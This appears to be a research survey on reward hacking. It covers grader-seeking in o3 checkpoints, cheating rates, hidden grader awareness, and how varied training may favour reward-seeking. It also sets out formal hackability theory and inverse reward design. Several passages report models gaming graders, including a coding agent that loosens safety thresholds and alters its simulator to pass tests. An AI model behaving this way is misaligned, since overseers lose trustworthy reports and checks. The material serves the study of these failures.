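The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. The model kept most of its promises after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar difference between the early and late checkpoints.

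The result partly supports both sides of the dispute about simple objectives. The drop to 9% suggests that a model that responds this strongly to its grader should also respond when someone repairs the grader. But the better behaviour may last only while the model expects grading. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against bad behaviour might only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward in a particular setting, in which case the model would do well on a repaired check without having changed its aim.

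The researchers considered other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, but found none adequate. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flawed rewards. The average shift in the grader's favour, measured on one style choice, was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to exploit rewards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

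In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not reproduce the reward-seeking effect reported for o3. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that verifiable rewards don't automatically produce reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues cite two related findings about newer models. In a 2026 evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Anthropic found that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. Awareness of a grader doesn't prove that a model pursues the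 grader's approval, but this finding means that reading the model's reasoning is not enough to rule that out.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, helps explain how training can spread a habit that nobody asked for:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

Here z measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and w is how much training favours that answer. The bars denote averages. The first term is selection, which is positive if training favours answers that have the trait. The second term measures changes in the trait itself as answers pass from one round to the next.

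Suppose 10% of a model's answers come from reasoning about the grader, and flaws in the tests let 90% of these pass, compared with 60% of the rest. If a round of training kept only passing answers and changed nothing else, the share would rise to 0.09/0.63, or about 14%. If both kinds of answer passed equally often, the share would stay at 10%. If repaired tests passed only 30% of the grader-focused answers and still passed 60% of the rest, the share would fall to about 5%. Repairing a check can therefore both block an exploit and reverse the selection that made grader-focused reasoning more common.

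*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this account during RLVR on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The traits were features of the model's internal activity, measured in a way that kept the second term of the equation at zero. For three features that the paper tracks closely, the initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction training moved the feature, but the size and course of the change varied. The equation accurately described the changes, but an early correlation alone would not predict how far a trait will spread.

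Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, 1,000 training updates in one environment could all reinforce a shortcut that works there. Spread over 20 environments, the same updates would reinforce each environment's shortcut only about 50 times, but could reinforce working out what the grader rewards all 1,000 times.

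An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, provided the training was diverse enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more diverse the training had to be.

This complicates the usual advice to train on more varied cases. Variety helped with the table questions, but it offers less protection against reward-seeking, which can succeed wherever there is a grader to satisfy. But doing what the user intended also works across environments, so the prediction doesn't mean that varied training must produce reward-seekers. Which behavior training produces may depend largely on how often the checks reward satisfying the grader more than doing the task, which is a reason to repair them before a long training run. The o3 experiments can't settle this because they follow a single run over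 time. A direct test would compare runs that use the same compute and equally sound checks but differ in the variety of their tasks.

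## What theory says about simple objectives

A simple check can correctly rank every behaviour its designer has seen and still fail on one that training finds later. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this problem an exact form. They call two objectives hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π and π′, with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

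Here J₁(π) is the average total reward that π earns under the first objective, and J₂(π) is the same for the second. If the first objective is what the designer wants and the second is what the designer wrote down, switching from π′ to π raises the written score but makes the result worse. If the set contains no such pair, the objectives are unhackable, and a higher written score never means a worse result.

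A simplification is a kind of unhackable objective. It turns some of the designer's strict preferences into ties, reverses none of them, and keeps the existing ties. People who defend a simple outer objective, F, are in effect hoping that F is a simplification of what they want.

A reward function can sometimes safely leave out things a person values. Suppose someone wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values the three rooms equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Roughly, omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters no more in total than the least important thing included.

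### Four ways to put away a cup

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. Its designer could judge it by a dense reward that includes points for speed, or by a flag that is 1 if the cup ends up on the shelf.

| Policy | Behaviour | True value | Dense reward | Success flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sets the cup down gently | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| B | Drops the cup onto the shelf, which is faster | 6 | 9 | 1 |
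| C | Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The dense reward wrongly ranks B above A, so a reward search that used it as F would end with B, worth 6. The flag scores A and B equally and ranks both above C, so it reverses no rankings and is a simplification. A search that used the flag would end with A or B, worth 8 on average if the tie is broken at random. The coarse objective does better because the detailed one ranks A and B in the wrong order.

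Suppose the search tries more rewards, and one of them trains policy D, in which the robot sweeps the glasses off the shelf to make room and then puts the cup there. D's true value is −5, and its flag is 1. The flag ranks D above doing nothing, but the designer would prefer doing nothing, so the flag has become hackable even though nobody changed it. If the choice among A, B and D is random, the average true value falls to about 3.7.

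The example supports the defenders as long as the set contains only the three known policies, but it supports the critics once the set grows. The scripted humanoid policies that scored well without walking were policies like D, written on purpose. The example also shows that hackability doesn't measure harm. The dense reward was hackable from the start and lost the designer 4 points, while the flag was unhackable until D appeared and can now lose the designer 15.

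### Why the guarantee fails on large sets

The flag can give the wrong ranking even without D. Suppose the robot chooses at random before each attempt, following A 70% of the time and C 30%. This mixture has a true value of 7 and an average flag of 0.7. B has a true value of 6 and a flag of 1, so the flag ranks B above the mixture, even though the designer would prefer the mixture. The same reversal happens with any mixture of A and C that uses A more than 60% of the time, but not always.

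Skalse and colleagues prove that some policy change will raise the score on the written objective while lowering the true value, unless the two objectives weight events in the same proportions. A policy's value is the sum, over situations and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by how often the policy encounters it. Suppose two kinds of event can vary freely, and the designer values both equally, but the written objective counts only the first. A policy change that adds one event of the first kind and removes two of the second raises the written score by 1 and lowers the true value by 1.

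On any set of policies with room to vary in every direction, two objectives are therefore unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies that may choose at random is such a set. So is the set of nearly optimal policies, which means that ignoring bad policies doesn't help. The coin-toss argument needs only that each objective is an average over attempts, so it also applies to an F that scores whole histories. (It assumes that an average can express what the designer wants, which, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* explains, requires preferences that meet certain consistency conditions.)

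For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. If the true objective changes gradually until it has reversed completely, any two policies must tie before their ranking flips, so no ranking has flipped at the first tie. The objective at that point is unhackable but not identical to the original. In the cup example, raising the value of B from 6 to 10 produces the same ranking as the flag.

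*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in this theorem. With only two policies, the first tie makes the objective constant, so it can't rank them. The set must contain at least three policies, and the frequencies with which they encounter situations and take actions must not all lie on one line.

A finished reward search has compared a finite number of trained policies, so a safe simple objective will usually exist for that set. But the theorem doesn't show that the designer's F is that objective. Checking this would require knowing how the designer ranks the trained policies, which don't exist until the search has run. The check would also have to be repeated whenever someone added a candidate or trained an agent for longer.

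Safe simplifications can also be rare. Skalse and colleagues analyzed an environment with two states and two actions, which has four policies that never choose at random. Reward functions can express 12 of the 24 possible orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be given equal value without making all four equal.

### How much a reversal matters

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it counts a reversal even if no training run would ever find the better policy. In their example, a robot could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, but it is not a concern that a dishwashing reward ignores this possibility.

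They suggest ignoring reversals whose loss is below some threshold. In the cup example, the reversals among A, B, C and their mixtures always lose less than 4 points. With a threshold of 4, the flag would pass on all of them and fail only when D arrived, because D is 5 points worse than doing nothing.

Another option is to compare the trained policy with one reference policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, describe a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues under which a policy hacks an objective if it beats the reference on the written score but does worse on the true one. If the reference is C, then D is a hack and the coin-tossing robot isn't. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a similar effect by applying the strict definition to just two policies, a reference and the best policy for the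 current reward.

The flag passes both looser tests on the known policies and fails both on D. The theorem about large sets is therefore, by itself, weak evidence against simple objectives, since many of the reversals it guarantees may be trivial. The serious danger is that a search finds a policy like D, and the theorem does not estimate how likely that is.

A correct F can also fail because the designer measures it in an imperfect simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large sets of policies, a simulator and reality will rank some pair in opposite orders, unless they agree on every ranking or one of them gives all policies the same value. The paper also limits the size of the disagreement. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so a policy can earn at most 100. If the simulator gets at most one step in a thousand wrong and ranks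 two policies in the opposite order from reality, the gap between them can't be more than about 9 points in both the simulator and reality. If it gets one step in a hundred wrong, the limit is about 50 points. Small errors add up over long tasks, and improving F doesn't remove them.

### Short objectives and capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, asks how much information an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. Its main example is a coding agent whose software sometimes triggers protective shutdowns. Because shutdowns count as outages, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it alters the simulator so its code still passes the tests. The designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but the paper argues there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

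Its main theorem gives a lower bound:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\Big)$$

The left side is the information that the written objective r̂ carries about what the designer wants, r\*. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. V† is the lowest average result that counts as safe. V̄ is the average result of pursuing an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, and σ̄ measures its spread. d_KL measures how far apart two probabilities are.

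The paper illustrates the theorem with a simpler case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe, so the spread no longer matters. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and the designer wants a 90% chance of a safe one. Then d_KL is about 5.5 bits, roughly the number needed to point to one safe outcome. But the designer writes the objective without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective has to identify safe alternatives as well. It needs at least 11 bits if each outcome is reachable half the time, and at least 5.5 million bits if each is reachable one time in a million.

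A success check of 1,000 characters contains at most 8,000 bits, so under these conditions a short F falls far below the bound. So does a hand-written dense reward, even one ten times longer. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a dense reward to a simple one.

Reward search doesn't supply the missing information either. It computes R from F, so R can't contain more about the designer's wishes than people put into the candidate rewards, the tests and F. A language model that writes or judges rewards is a partial exception, because it adds information about what people usually want. Still, the paper applies its conclusion to every objective that current industrial training methods produce.

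The conclusion depends on strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent starts and never revises it.
- The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score on the written objective.
- What the designer wants is unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach.
- Knowing how the designer values one outcome reveals nothing about the others.

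The last assumption is the least realistic, since someone who dislikes one broken glass will dislike two. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups that the designer values equally. The paper argues that this barely helps a coding agent, because any one group may be almost as hard to reach as a single outcome. But in Go the groups are wins and losses, and a strong player can usually reach a win. The bound then shrinks to a few bits at most, and the rule for winning supplies at least that many.

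Whether the theorem applies to a short F thus depends on the task. It doesn't apply to one for a board game if the designer cares only about winning, but it might apply to one for an agent with wide access to the world. The robots in the reward-search experiments are far from the agent the theorem describes, because most can't plan around their tests, and their training ends before they find the best policy. The paper also leaves open whether its results cover systems that stop learning before deployment, because such systems don't explicitly pursue an objective once they are in use.

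The word "catastrophe" also needs a careful definition. An early version of the paper defined it by the result a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. Marklund and colleagues, who wrote both papers, later called that definition problematic because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. Their new definition uses two reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a city with its building blocks shuffled at random. A result is catastrophic to the degree that its value falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value.

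On this scale, D is worse than having no robot, but a few broken glasses are a tiny part of what people have built. The information bound still holds mathematically, but reading it as a warning of catastrophe also requires showing that the agent would undo much of what people value, which depends on what the agent can reach.

A third theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is more encouraging. It considers agents that stay close to a mixture of the best policies available without knowledge of the designer's particular wishes. However little information the designer can provide, pursuing some objective within that limit weakly enough does better than those default policies. This only requires some chance that some of the defaults are really better than others. A short objective can therefore be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. A reward search adds pressure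 on F with every candidate it tries, so a longer search can lose this benefit even when each agent's training stays the same.

### Treating the objective as evidence

With inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to learn more from a written objective by considering why the designer wrote it. They assume that the designer is limited, so the written reward may differ from the intended one by mistake, whereas in the optimal reward problem R differs from F because the agent is limited. Their key assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training world.

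They describe a reward by weights on features, such as the number of steps on grass. The method gives each possible set of true weights, w, a probability:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\;P(w)$$

The written weights are w̃, and φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot would collect by following them in the training world. The product of w and φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were what the designer wanted. β sets how skilled the designer is, and P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so the result depends on how well the chosen reward does compared with the alternatives.

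Suppose the training world has grass and dirt but no lava. The robot encounters no lava there, whatever reward the designer writes, so the lava weight has no effect on the formula. The robot learns nothing about whether lava is good or bad, and its estimate of the lava weight stays uncertain.

The robot then plans for the worst case among weights drawn from these probabilities. For example, say a six-step route crosses one lava square, a detour takes ten steps, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If the written reward gives lava a weight of 0, a robot that takes it literally crosses the lava, because the short route scores −0.6 and the detour scores −1. If the true weight could also be −10, the worst case for the short route is −10.6, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

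Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, it entered lava squares far less often than a robot that took the reward literally.

In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and no signal for lava, because the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The method still worked well if the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers, but much less well if a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier had to give lava one of those labels. Another test used two sets of sensors that agreed during training. In the test world, one set registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass, and the cautious robot went to a square that both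 registered as the target.

The method also has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The true reward must be among the candidates the method considers, which in these experiments were all weighted sums of features. The method also makes the simplifying assumption that the designer's mistakes are independent rather than systematic.

### Applying it to the outer objective

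A reward search could treat F in the same way. It would keep the reward whose agent does well under every objective the designer might plausibly have meant, rather than the one whose agent scores highest on F. If the shelf was empty in every test and holds glasses only after deployment, the tests provide no evidence about the value of glasses, so a cautious system would leave them alone, provided that broken glass is among the features it considers. This approach would reduce the risk from situations the designer never tested.

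It could fail if D was possible in the tests but the designer didn't think of it. Suppose the invented example has two possible designers. The first minds broken glass and values D at −5, while the second doesn't mind and values it at 6. Either could have written the plain flag or a flag with a penalty for breakages. With the penalty, the search ends with A or B, worth 8 on average to either designer. With the plain flag, it ends with A, B or D, worth 3.7 on average to the first designer and 7.3 to the second.

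According to the method, a designer who minded would have written the penalty. If the two designers start out equally likely and β is 2, the probability that the designer minds falls below one in a thousand. Even a planner that prepares for the worst of a few hundred sampled possibilities would probably miss this one. But if the method assumes that the designer had only A, B and C in mind, the plain flag and the penalised flag look equally good to both designers. The probability then stays at one half, and the cautious search rejects D. We can't tell from the flag which assumption is right.

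The earlier cases suggest this matters in practice. In NetHack, the agent could meet and eat a yellow mold during training, so the method might treat the success check as evidence that its designers were content with the trick. The practitioners Booth and colleagues studied made systematic mistakes. One wrote a reward that favoured staying at the water in layouts where the food was far away. If the method assumed this person was skilled at designing rewards, it would infer that they wanted the agent to stay at the water in those layouts.

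Inverse reward design would therefore remove some specification risk but add an assumption about how people choose objectives. An error in that assumption may be harder to find than an error in F, because checking it means finding out what the designer had considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions when it is uncertain. The answer to "Does it matter if the glasses break?" would settle the cup example, because it provides information that the flag did not contain.
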